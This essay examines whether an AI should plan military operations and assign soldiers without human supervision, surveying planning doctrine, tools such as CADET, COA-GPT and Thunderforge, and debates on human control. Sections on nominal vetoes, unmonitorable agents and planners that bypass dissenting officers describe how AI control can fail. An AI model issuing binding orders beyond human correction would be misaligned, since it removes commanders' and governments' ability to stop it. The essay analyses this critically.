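# The ethics of an AI that plans military operations and assigns soldiers without human supervision

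## What does a planner at the operational level decide?

Military planning turns a political aim into orders for particular units. Commanders do it with staff officers, who gather information, make calculations and draft the orders, and software has given them some help since at least the early 1990s. Progress in artificial intelligence may allow a planning system (software that produces plans for the use of forces) to do the whole job. However capable it is, a decision-support system only recommends, and a commander accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. An unsupervised planner's plans would become orders without anyone approving them or being able to stop them. The systems that armed forces officially describe in 2026 only recommend, and the unsupervised planner is a future system. Whether anyone should ever field one depends a good deal on what goes into a military plan and whom it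 affects.

### Three levels of command

At the strategic level, governments and their most senior commanders set the aims of a war and provide the forces for it. At the tactical level, units fight. The operational level lies between them. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines it as the level at which commanders plan, conduct and sustain campaigns and major operations to reach strategic objectives within a theatre. For example, a government decides to defend a province, and a company commander with perhaps 120 soldiers decides which side of a street to advance along. A planner at the operational level decides which divisions go to the province, in what order they arrive, and which other front will have to manage without them.

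In NATO, member governments set political direction through the North Atlantic Council, and Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE) turns it into military tasks. Joint force commands do the operational-level planning, and component commands, responsible for domains such as land, sea or air, write the tactical plans. Each component command submits its proposal to the operational commander for approval, and SHAPE reviews the operational plan before merging it into the strategic one. An unsupervised planner that replaced only one of these headquarters would still have people above it setting its tasks and people below it carrying out its orders.

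### From the mission to the order

NATO's operations planning process and the US Army's Military Decision Making Process (MDMP) consist of nearly the same seven activities. The MDMP remains the primary planning process for division staffs, according to the US Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on large-scale combat operations.

Planning begins when a warning order arrives from the headquarters above. In NATO practice, each headquarters then activates a planning group, according to *Planning and assessment*, a handbook chapter from CIMIC-COE, a centre for civil-military cooperation. The group's first concern is time. When headquarters plan one after another, each should use no more than a third of the time available, as a guide, so that subordinates can make their own plans and prepare their troops.

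Mission analysis comes next. Staff officers reason from facts to deductions to conclusions. In a NATO example, the ports in the theatre can handle only limited traffic, so heavy forces cannot land there quickly, which means some enabling units must go ahead to expand the ports. Before anyone has drawn up a plan, the staff has already concluded that certain people must arrive before everyone else. The staff also works out the enemy's most likely and most dangerous moves, makes assumptions where it lacks information, and lists the limits on the commander's freedom. These include law and national caveats, which are restrictions that a government places on the use of its own troops. In an alliance, a caveat that keeps one country's soldiers out of a task may leave that task to another country's soldiers.

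The commander takes part in this analysis personally and validates the results. The analysis produces the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end, which guides subordinates when the plan fails.

The staff then develops courses of action, which are candidate plans that each state which units do what, where, when and why. Under the MDMP, the officers compare the two sides' fighting strength, generate options, position the forces for each option and assign headquarters to control them. They then war-game each course of action against the enemy's probable responses, looking for shortages, collisions and unexamined risks. The staff reworks any course of action that isn't feasible or acceptable. In US Army usage, "acceptable" means that the advantage justifies the cost and the risk.

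Values enter planning most openly when the staff compares the remaining courses of action. It judges them against criteria such as speed, simplicity or expected losses, and the order of preference can change with the weight given to each criterion. The commander then chooses one, and the staff writes it up as an order with annexes for matters such as supply, medical care and engineering. At higher headquarters, the result can run to hundreds of pages. Planning continues after the order is written because events falsify assumptions and the staff has to revise the plan.

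### Which parts could software take over?

In *Artificial intelligence at the operational level of war*, Davis (2022) proposed dividing operational planning into component functions so that narrow AI systems, each built for one kind of task, could process them separately.

The method is sensible engineering, but it can hide a transfer of authority. Almost none of the pieces looks, on its own, like the decision about who fights. A headquarters could automate them one at a time, each for a good reason, and end up with a commander who chooses among options whose assumptions, positions and forecasts no person worked out.

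*Artificial Intelligence and Operational-Level Planning* (Branch, 2018), by a US Army major, gives the most detailed account of such a division of labour for the MDMP. It imagines a system named Mission Assistance Computing that helps the staff of a division. Branch calls this planning "operational-level", although armies usually class a division as a tactical formation. The process is the same at higher headquarters. The paper opens with an invented but ordinary emergency in which a division learns that it will deploy within weeks, in the summer, when experienced staff officers are leaving and their replacements have not arrived.

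| Step of the MDMP | The machine's part in Branch's scheme | The people's part |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Takes in the higher order, doctrine and past lessons; fills in a first warning order | Framing the operation and its timeline |
| Mission analysis | Extracts the unit's tasks; correlates terrain, weather, enemy and population data; suggests a mission statement | Writing the problem statement; approving or editing the outputs |
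| Course of action development | Calculates movement over terrain and time | Devising the courses of action |
| War game | Simulates engagements; projects attrition and remaining combat power | Running the game and briefing the result |
| Comparison and approval | None proposed | All of it |
| Orders production | Drafts the order and annexes; flags contradictions between them | Editing and approving |

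He reasoned that a program can draft a mission statement, because it follows a formula from the unit's tasks, but that saying what the problem is takes abstract thought, which he judged the AI of 2018 to lack. He also wrote that no existing system could orchestrate a course of action in the detail needed for artillery, intelligence and movement. These claims about capability rested on his stated assumption that no significant breakthrough in AI would come within five years. Large language models came within that time, so the claims need to be reassessed. He also left the objectives and the ethical thinking in a human-machine team to people, and a more capable machine does not by itself change that division.

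Branch also recounted earlier attempts. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 with an interest in automating planning tasks. Its researchers found that a system to support human planners was feasible, but that fully automated planning was neither possible nor wanted by the military. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which grew out of the initiative, helped plan how to move military material across the world during the Gulf War of 1991. A parallel Army project for corps staffs, ARES, fell short because the computers of the time could not model many units acting at once.

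He acknowledged that planners who rely on the machine may lose the ability to plan without it, and that staffs at different headquarters may talk to each other less once a system retrieves the answers from the other headquarters' order. He thought the gain in speed and accuracy was worth those risks, provided that staffs also trained with degraded systems. He argued for a design but did not test it, so his monograph supports claims about where software might fit, but not about how well it would perform.

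Branch did not have his machine compare courses of action. A system that did would need the criteria written as an objective function, the quantity it is built to maximise or minimise. The people who write that function keep real control over the general direction of the plans, but writing it does not let them decide, or even see, where each battalion goes.

### What allocation means for the people in the units

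Allocation is the assignment of units, and so of the people in them, to tasks and places. The standard roles carry very different dangers.

The main effort is the unit whose success matters most at that stage. It gets the most artillery, engineers and air support, and it often meets the hardest resistance. The reserve waits until the commander sends it to exploit a success or stop a collapse, so its soldiers may sit out the battle or enter it at the worst point. A unit making a diversion attacks, or appears to attack, somewhere the commander is not seeking a decisive result, in order to draw enemy forces there. The better it does this, the more enemy fire it takes. A rear guard stays in contact with the enemy while others withdraw, and may not get away itself. Replacements are soldiers who fill gaps in worn-down units, and where the commander sends them helps determine which battalion goes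 home to rest and which stays in the line.

In an invented river crossing with three brigades of 4,000 soldiers each, the staff expects 80 deaths in the brigade making the main crossing, 40 in the brigade making a diversion downstream, and 4 in the reserve. At this stage, a soldier's chance of dying is 1 in 50, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, depending only on the brigade. If the commander swaps the diversion brigade with the reserve, and the two are equally capable, the expected total stays at 124, but most of the diversion's danger moves from one group of 4,000 people to another. This is a risk redistribution, a change that lowers the danger to some people and raises it for others. An account of the plan that gives only total losses would not show it.

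In this sense, a plan can settle who is likely to die before anyone aims a weapon. The outcome also depends on luck, the enemy and the decisions of junior leaders, and casualty forecasts can be badly wrong. Staffs still make these forecasts as a routine part of planning. In NATO's process, the planning group estimates where and when casualties might occur and of what type, counting disease and accidents as well as battle. Commanders have a duty to consider how to limit casualties, and they also use the estimate to judge how much loss political leaders and the public will tolerate. The attrition figures in Branch's war game would come from weapons data and the probability that a given shot kills. *Military Decision-Making Process*, a U.S. Army handbook for staffs, says in a preface that their work affects the soldier "at the tip of the spear" and is not a box-ticking exercise.

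Plans also distribute danger among people outside the army. A route through a town endangers the people who live there, but the attacker may lose more soldiers by going around it. International humanitarian law, which regulates conduct in war, distinguishes combatants from civilians. Combatants are members of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, other than medical and religious personnel. They may lawfully fight, and the enemy may lawfully attack them unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Civilians are all people who do not belong to the armed forces, and they are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting.

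Under the rule of distinction, parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Neither rule limits how many of a commander's own soldiers may die for an objective or determines how to share the danger among them. Planners have their own legal duties, and legal advice is a key part of NATO planning, but the choice of which unit to send on a diversion and which to hold in reserve is mostly a matter of command judgement, military custom and ethics rather than this law.

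### Three grades of machine authority

Discussions of military AI usually describe human control in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop can watch and intervene. When people are off the loop, the system acts without human approval or supervision. *Human in the loop Considerations for Artificial Intelligence C2* (2020), from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, treats the level of human control as an important consideration in designing and operating such systems.

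Applied to planning, this gives three grades of authority. A system may recommend a plan, which takes effect only if a commander adopts it. It may decide subject to veto, so that the plan takes effect unless a person stops it in time. Or it may decide alone, which makes it an unsupervised planner. The same software could run at any of the three grades, because the grade depends on the authority people give it, not on its capability. A veto can also provide very little control. An officer with twenty minutes to object to a 300-page order is nominally on the loop, but will struggle to find the one paragraph that leaves a battalion without a way out.

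It also matters which decisions the human in the loop makes. A soldier may personally decide on every shot even though no person decided on the plan that put the soldier at the crossing. A commander can also approve every line of a plan that sends out drones to select their own targets. A rule requiring a human decision for each use of a weapon would prohibit those drones but not the unsupervised planner.

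## How much of this planning can AI do now?

Software can turn a commander's concept into a detailed tactical plan within seconds, and in a few tests the plans have matched or beaten those of human staffs. There is much less evidence for operational planning. Language models can now propose courses of action, a task that Branch left to people in 2018. But the tests with published scores involve single battles or air missions, and in several of them people supplied part of the plan.

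### From an order to a ranked list of plans

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a complete design. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry and Kim at the country's Agency for Defense Development. The paper reports no experiments, so it is a good guide to the parts such a system needs but provides no evidence that they would work together.

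Planning starts with an order from a higher headquarters. Because the order is text, a language model can extract the assigned tasks, the implied tasks and the limits. Other models process images, speech and sensor readings. Mapping software combines layers for rivers, roads, high ground and weather into one map of the terrain.

The system then has to work out where the enemy is, and reconnaissance rarely finds every unit. In this design, the software starts with a template of how the enemy's doctrine arranges forces, with command posts on high ground along the main axis of attack and artillery behind the hills. It fits the template to the real terrain, corrects it with sightings, and then estimates the positions of unseen units. The resulting map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines, and a plan may depend heavily on the estimates.

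Next, the system generates courses of action. Park and colleagues claim that current AI can produce all the possible options if it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces, but that can't be literally true of a large operation. If 16 units can each use any of four bridges, there are more than four billion ways to assign units to bridges, even ignoring timing. A program has to search selectively or simplify the problem, and either choice can exclude a good plan without anyone noticing.

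The system simulates each candidate plan against the enemy's most likely course of action. It scores the results on measures such as the probability of success and expected losses, then recommends the best plan and shows where the others did better or worse. When new information arrives, it updates the enemy map and repeats the comparison.

The simulation is cruder at the operational level, where there are too many people and weapons to represent individually. The model instead moves unit symbols across a grid and gives each unit an index of combat power based on its weapons and type. This index leaves out leadership, morale and training, which researchers have included in simulations of small units. A commander would want to know about these when deciding which division can stay at the front for another month.

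### Search, reinforcement learning and language models

Planning programs differ most in how they produce candidate plans. The older method is a search guided by rules written by experts. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, a US Army tool from around 2000. A commander supplied a sketch and a short statement of the concept, usually between 2 and 20 high-level tasks. In about 20 seconds on a laptop, CADET broke these into up to 500 detailed actions, assigned them to units, chose routes, estimated losses and supplies, and predicted enemy reactions along with possible replies.

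CADET had to handle all these problems together, because a unit's route affects when it arrives, its arrival time affects which enemy it meets, and its losses in that fight affect what it can do next. To make the program faster, CADET's developers gave up any guarantee of finding the best plan. They also rejected methods from game theory that would have let it devise its own strategy, partly because they wanted the result to follow the commander's concept. Branch's claim that no system could orchestrate a detailed course of action was too strong even in 2018, because CADET could already do so, at least as a prototype that started from a human idea.

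In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It needs a simulator and a great deal of practice, but not a commander's concept. In one simulated river crossing, a reinforcement-learning program needed 112,000 battles to reach its best performance. Its training is specific to the map and forces used, so a change in either may require more training.

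A language model is already trained on a vast amount of text, so planners can give it doctrine, a map description and a list of units, receive a plan within seconds, and ask for changes in ordinary English. A language-model agent is a program that lets such a model use other software, such as a simulator, and act on the results. This flexibility explains much of the recent interest. However, a model can write a fluent plan that sends a unit across a bridge too weak to carry it.

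Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports a more general objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token (a fragment of a word) it reads or writes, so it will sometimes make errors when it answers problems that need more. This argument applies to a language model working alone. A planning system can pass route calculations to conventional software and reject plans that fail a check, but its reliability then depends on whether the checks cover the model's mistakes.

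### Tests of machine plans

Goecks and Waytowich (2024) made an early attempt to use a language model for military planning. In *COA-GPT*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo short extracts from military doctrine and a scenario in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The model gave each unit one order at the start, either to move to a point and fight whatever it met or to attack a particular enemy unit.

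The researchers, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. With text input and no human comments, COA-GPT scored higher on average than the earlier reinforcement-learning programs. The best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, and the human expert lost the fewest. The researchers suggest that the difference may arise because COA-GPT couldn't change its orders once the battle started, while the expert steered units throughout.

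The enemy in this test was weak. The game's standard software moved enemy units to fixed defensive positions, where they fired at whatever came within range, and one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. The human comments also contained a good deal of the planning. In the second comment, a human told the model which unit should hold a particular bridge and how to divide most of the others between two enemy artillery positions.

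An objective function can conceal moral choices. The system gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or retreating across. Trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit therefore left the score unchanged, and harm to civilians was not counted. This is acceptable in a small experiment, but a real planner's score would also have to weigh friendly losses against military gains, and somebody would have to choose the weights.

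COA-GPT is still experimental. It was part of a large exercise in California in July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Officers can now direct it by drawing on a shared map. Amar Marathe, the programme's manager, said, "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI". The Army's account does not include scores for the quality of COA-GPT's plans.

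Kott and colleagues compared CADET's plans with human ones more carefully. They took five brigade scenarios from past exercises, along with the plans that human staffs had written for them, and had CADET write plans from the same concepts. They put half of the human plans in CADET's visual style and half of CADET's plans in the human style, so that officers who disliked or admired computers couldn't grade by appearance. Nine judges, mostly serving officers, each graded four plans from different scenarios without knowing whether a human or CADET had written them.

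On a ten-point scale where 5 meant the typical quality of current practice, the CADET plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. The human plans took about 16 person-hours each and the CADET plans about 0.4. But a retired officer had edited the CADET plans, changing or deleting up to 3% of the entries, and people had supplied the basic concept for every plan. With roughly 36 gradings and a standard deviation of about 2, the test could easily have missed a difference of a full point. The result supports the claim that software can do the laborious part of tactical planning about as well as a staff, but it is not evidence that software would choose a good concept.

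The newest figures come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, planners had to work out how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons available. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude described subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He expected that a human would have to check the plans and make the decision "for the foreseeable future".

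The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the same experiment more favourably, reporting that the machines were about as accurate as people. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and the organisers thought a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. If a tool produced 6,000 plans and 70% were valid, 1,800 would be bad, far more than a staff could check by hand in that hour.

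In the third experiment, seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports initial results in which 97% of the best machine system's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the human plans. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the machines took less than one. These figures compare the best machine with typical human performance, and Henley doesn't say how many plans there were or how they were judged. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which had been part of Claude's example of a machine error in the previous experiment, so people had to add its effects by hand. The results are good evidence that these tools can help people who have minutes to plan air missions, but weak evidence about a headquarters that has weeks to plan a campaign.

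An experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal, compared a traditional human staff with one that used AI agents for mission analysis. The AI-assisted staff worked more efficiently and wrote better documents, but the article stresses that people still had to oversee the work.

Park and colleagues describe Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which advanced language models played the leaders of opposing states in simulated nuclear crises. The models responded to each other's moves and assessed how the confrontation might escalate. This is evidence that they can reason about an opponent who reacts, which the fixed defenders in the COA-GPT test did not require. But the models were making strategic choices for a whole state, and a model could do that well and still be unable to coordinate the movement of a division and its fuel.

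### Thunderforge and the Agent Network

Thunderforge is the system closest to operational planning. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded Scale AI a contract to build a prototype. The prototype was to combine Scale AI's agents with Microsoft's language models and Lattice, a software platform from the defence company Anduril (DefenseScoop, 2025). Its first users were to be the US military commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. According to the Unit, Thunderforge's purposes include "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment" (quoted in Defense One, 2025). Theatre-wide resource allocation can determine which units receive scarce transport, ammunition or air defence, and so affects how much danger each unit faces.

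Defense One (2025) reported in May that Indo-Pacific Command had used online AI tools in the first part of Pacific Sentry, a major exercise, and was about to add Thunderforge in the second. Thunderforge runs simulations and assesses courses of action. Success in the exercise helps the command's components get certified as ready for combat.

Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising an e-book, claims that AI agents can cut strategic and operational planning time by 36%. It refers to results from Thunderforge, but doesn't explain who did the planning, what it was compared with or whether the plans were any good. The figure also covers planning as a whole, not mission analysis in particular.

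Scale AI's description of the commander's role has varied. When it announced Thunderforge, the company promised workflows "always under human oversight". A year later, in *Securing America’s Decision Advantage*, written for the company, Tadross and Jonker (2026) argued that the speed of modern war requires commanders to move from being in the loop, which they described as reviewing every packet of data by hand, to being on the loop, which they described as setting strategic intent and directing the machine's logic. They still expected a commander to make decisions, so they were not proposing an unsupervised planner. But both descriptions could fit a system whose plans take effect unless someone objects. They also wrote that the agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight, which is an aim rather than a result.

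The Pentagon launched a broader project, the Agent Network, on 25 June 2026, with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the current name of the US Department of Defense), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. Officials told MeriTalk that the agents would also recommend courses of action and speed up work that now needs manual coordination, with people in supervisory roles. The contractors include Palantir, whose software underlies the Maven Smart System that US forces used in the 2026 campaign against Iran.

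The official release states that the Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The first assurance covers only targets, and the second does not specify how much of a plan a commander must examine before approving it. This matters because the Department of War gives the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

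An intelligence security official not directly involved in the project told Defense One that tracking the performance of every agent across the department is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

Planning also includes routine work, some of which software may take over sooner. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined two operational-level processes: ammunition resupply for Army artillery and the cycle that assigns air missions. It concluded that decision-support systems could make both faster and more flexible, with fewer staff. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress about a similar tool for supply and risk at Indo-Pacific Command. Such tools can shape a campaign even if nobody calls them planners, because a brigade can't make the main attack without ammunition.

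### What an unsupervised planner would still need

An unsupervised planner would need reliable data about both sides. Headquarters often have outdated reports on their own units, and the enemy uses camouflage and decoys to mislead them. Park and colleagues warn that poor analysis of the battlefield leads to wrong predictions about the enemy and then to plans that fail. Today, a staff officer who doubts a figure can call the battalion and ask. An unsupervised planner would have to recognise that a report was suspicious, then wait or seek better information before issuing an order. Stanley's testimony describes continuing work to build a single trusted source of data for US forces, so even the data on friendly forces is incomplete.

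The AI would also need a valid model of an enemy who adapts. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledged that their simulated opponent was simplistic and proposed future simulations that capture enemy commanders' intentions. This is difficult because the enemy changes its own plan as it sees the AI's plan carried out. An enemy that learned the planner's preferences could set a trap for it. US Army experimenters asked whether tools such as CADET would make plans more predictable. They compared two teams of eight officers, only one of which had the tools, and found no sign that the software encouraged planning by the book, but a comparison of just two teams is only mildly reassuring.

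Finally, its developers would need a way to test plans without fighting. An air force can compare thousands of simulated strikes, but a real campaign happens only once, so nobody learns how the rejected plans would have turned out. A simulator can replace war as a test only to the extent that someone has checked it against reality. Park and colleagues list validation among the unsolved problems, along with data availability and robustness in uncertain conditions.

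Searching through more plans can make this problem worse. Suppose that all the candidate plans are equally good, and that the simulator's score for each one is off by a random amount, independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan with the highest score is then the one the simulator overrates most. On average, its score will be about 8 points too high if it was chosen from three plans, and about 32 points too high if it was chosen from 1,000. Running the same simulator again won't help if its errors come from a false assumption about the enemy, since every run will repeat the assumption. Human staffs overrate their favourite plans too, but they usually compare only a few, and a commander can reject one that depends on something implausible.

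No state is publicly known to have fielded an unsupervised planner at the operational level. Park and colleagues consider a fully autonomous decision-making model still a significant challenge, and want final authority to stay with human commanders in any case. Tadross and Jonker write that China is reorganising its forces around "command brains", but they work for a company selling a rival system, and their post gives no evidence that such a system can issue orders without a person's approval. Most of the public evidence is American. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how mature military planning systems are, so a classified system could be more advanced than any described here.

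## Who decides how force is applied when an AI writes the plan?

A commander who signs a plan formally authorizes everything in it, but may have decided only a small part of it. A plan contains several decisions, and the signature does not show which ones people made and which ones software made.

### The decisions inside a plan

Someone has to set the goal, fix the limits, choose which options to consider, rank them and give the order. In the river crossing with three brigades, the decisions might look like this:

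| Decision | What it settles | In the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the operation is for | Get a force onto the far bank by Friday, with acceptable losses |
| Limits | What the plan may not do | No serious damage to the town |
| Options | Which plans the general sees | Three plans out of 300 |
| Ranking | What makes one plan better than another | A day's delay counts as much as 20 deaths |
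| Order | Whether the plan takes effect | The general signs |

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that decision-support systems can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. One program may therefore both write the options and rank them. Suppose it builds 300 plans for a crossing and shows the general the three with the best scores. All three send the 3rd Brigade on the diversion, because the score counts lost equipment by value and the brigade's old vehicles are worth less. The general compares crossing sites and timetables, then signs the second plan. She has decided where and when to cross, but not who makes the diversion, because that was the same in all three plans. She could have rejected them and asked why the 3rd Brigade kept getting the job, but only if she had noticed the pattern.

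The program also decided part of the goal, even though the general wrote it, because it had to turn "acceptable losses" into a number before it could compare plans. If it set the limit at 150 deaths, it would discard a plan in which 160 soldiers would die but the fighting would stay well away from the town, and the general might have preferred that plan.

People also choose differently when the same facts are described in another way, and Wood and colleagues list these framing effects among the dangers of decision support. A screen could correctly show either that 99% of the diversion brigade will survive or that 40 of its soldiers will die.

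Human staffs can steer a commander in the same ways. An officer who wants a particular plan approved can place it between two that nobody would accept. Anyone who argues that software takes authority away from commanders therefore has to explain what it adds to the influence staffs already have.

### The argument from initiative and interpretation

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) offers such an explanation. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, writes about language-model agents that combine battlefield data and manage battles where people may be killed. She does not discuss operational planning, but a planning agent would do much of the same work on a larger scale.

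Her argument starts with the decisions these agents take over. Older software stops for human input at points its developers fixed in advance. A language-model agent can decide for itself whether it has enough information, whether to send another drone to look, and when to consult anyone. Even if its instructions specify when it must ask, the model interprets those instructions. It also decides what to make of conflicting evidence, such as when drone footage shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request suggests a different number. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as events unfold, drawing on its memory of earlier operations.

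The next premise is that these steps largely determine the outcome. A force's choice of target depends mainly on the mission's purpose and on data about the possible targets, and the agent would process both.

Davidovic then argues that human judgment must, at a minimum, help explain and justify what happened. Merely having to press a button before the strike could occur does not meet that standard. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld evidence of his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains why the man was charged. She concludes that someone who reasons only about material that an agent has selected is not exercising the human judgment that international proposals call for.

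She argues that people cannot supervise the agent by watching it work, because it makes too many choices too quickly for anyone to follow. Monitoring it would itself require an AI capable of interpretation. People would then be judging whether one system was checking another properly, not whether to strike.

The paper does not address what is probably the best reply, that commanders have always depended on other people's selections. Before a commander sees any plan, a NATO staff may have concluded that engineers must go ahead to expand a port. Intelligence officers discard most of what they receive. The police officer in Davidovic's analogy is human. If his selection displaces the prosecutor's judgment, then a staff's selection displaces the general's, and generals already had little authority for an AI to take away.

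This reply is right that selection alone cannot be the problem, but a human staff differs from a program in ways that help a general find out what the staff left out. The supply officer and the intelligence officer have different jobs and may contradict each other in front of her, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Officers are also under military law, and the general knows from working with them which ones tend to be too optimistic. Software, however, can keep a record of all 297 rejected plans, and it lacks an officer's career incentive to hide bad news. A decision-support system that let the general search those plans, change the weights and see how the results changed could give her more control than a staff that brings her three slides.

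Comparing an AI planner to a military staff makes sense only if a commander at the end of the process can question its work. The comparison can therefore justify a well-designed decision-support system, but not an unsupervised planner.

Davidovic's minimum standard is also less decisive than she suggests, because an outcome can have several explanations. The general's wish to cross by Friday explains why there was a battle, but not why the 3rd Brigade's soldiers were the ones under fire downstream. Humans can exercise judgment over one decision in a plan and not another, so the claim that "a human decided" is of little use unless it specifies which decision.

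Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic. She recommends better testing, parts of the system that no language model interprets, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. She also warns that a nominal sign-off can do harm by distracting governments from safeguards that might work.

### Is it enough to set the goal?

Many armies practise mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. A supporter of unsupervised planning could say that a general who gives her intent to an AI planner is doing what generals have long done with colonels. The Defense Innovation Unit made a similar comparison in January 2026, when it offered a prize for software that directs groups of autonomous vehicles. In a passage that Davidovic quotes, it asked for tools that let people "work the way they already command", using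 plain language about effects, limits, timing and priorities.

The comparison with mission command works better when it includes the level above the general's headquarters. A joint commander who gives a general her mission also leaves her to allocate the brigades, so armies already delegate such choices, and an unsupervised planner would take the general's place. Within her headquarters alone, the comparison looks weak. She lets each brigade commander choose how to fight, but she still decides which brigade makes the main crossing and which makes the diversion, and the planner would take over that decision.

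Mission command depends on the kind of subordinate who receives the orders. The joint commander can delegate so much because the general shares his training, will ask when an order is unclear, and has a duty to refuse one that is plainly unlawful. He can also overrule or dismiss her during the operation. If nobody can stop the AI planner, the commander lacks that power, however well the planner interprets his intent.

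A statement of intent is short because its writer expects readers to fill the gaps in the same way. Davidovic gives the example of an agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", which creates its own sub-goals for surveillance and interception and rearranges them when a new radar track appears. At the operational level the gaps can be political. Suppose a planner has to keep a supply road open while the enemy shells it from hills across a neutral country's border. Seizing the hills may be the surest solution. A human general would know that her government had to make that decision, even if nobody had written it down.

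The people who set the AI's goal can add rules about borders, dams, refugees and the capital's water supply, but they will still miss something. A capable language model might recognise many unwritten limits, perhaps more reliably than an exhausted officer does, though this needs testing. If it misreads one and no person reviews its orders, the mistake may go unnoticed until troops cross the border.

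A person who sets the goal therefore keeps authority only over the choices that the goal determines and those the person can still correct. A narrow goal, such as routing fuel trucks on safe roads, may determine almost everything that matters, but a broad one, such as "defend the province", determines very little.

### Civilian control and delegated authority

Under civilian control of the military, officials who answer to the public decide whether the armed forces fight, for what purpose and within what limits. Ministers don't have to choose crossing sites themselves. On a narrow reading, civilian control would therefore allow an unsupervised planner, because the cabinet would set the aims and the software would plan how to achieve them. The software might even follow orders more reliably than a general, who may delay an order he dislikes or leak information to undermine it.

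Governments need to be able to change their minds as a war develops. A cabinet that accepted a campaign with 500 expected deaths may want to negotiate when the forecast reaches 5,000. To do that, it needs an honest account of why the forecast changed, someone it can question about the alternatives, and a chance to halt the plan. It could instruct the planner to stop and report if losses passed a certain level, which would help but would also restore some human supervision.

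Human staffs also restrain civilian leaders. A president who wanted to use the army against a lawful opposition would today need many officers to plan the operation, and some of them might refuse or warn others. With an AI planner, the president would need far fewer officers, as would a faction that gained access to the system. Units would still have to carry out the orders, but each might see only its own part of the plan, which could look harmless.

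It is also unclear whether anyone can give an AI, which holds no office, the authority to order people into danger. An officer holds a post with defined powers and duties, and a superior can remove the officer from it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, defines the US chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". Software is not an individual in any ordinary sense, so a planner that issued its own orders would not fit easily into that chain. However, the memorandum defines the term for its own purposes, and nobody can enforce the memorandum against the government in court.

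Machines already give instructions that people must obey. Drivers stop at a red light because officials installed it and decided what it would require. An AI planner is different because nobody has decided what its orders will contain. If a general gave a standing order to carry out whatever the planner issues, soldiers would formally be obeying her. But she would have authorized the orders without judging their contents, as if she had signed blank orders for a clerk to fill in.

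Despite the objection from office, a legislature could pass a law that made an AI planner's orders binding. But the objection means that a military shouldn't acquire such a commander through a software upgrade, and that lawmakers would need substitutes for what an office provides, especially a duty to answer questions and a means of removal.

### What law and policy cover now

International humanitarian law already places duties on planners. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to protect civilians. Staff officers can therefore have duties of their own, along with the commander who approves their work.

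The drafters assumed that people would do the planning. If an unsupervised planner orders an attack, the much better reading of the article is that the people who put the planner into use planned or decided upon the attack. One could argue instead that nobody did, but that reading would let an army escape a legal duty by using software to plan. The treaty, however, uses "attack" for acts of violence against the adversary. A decision to keep one division in reserve and leave another on the front line is not an attack, and much of operational planning therefore falls outside the article.

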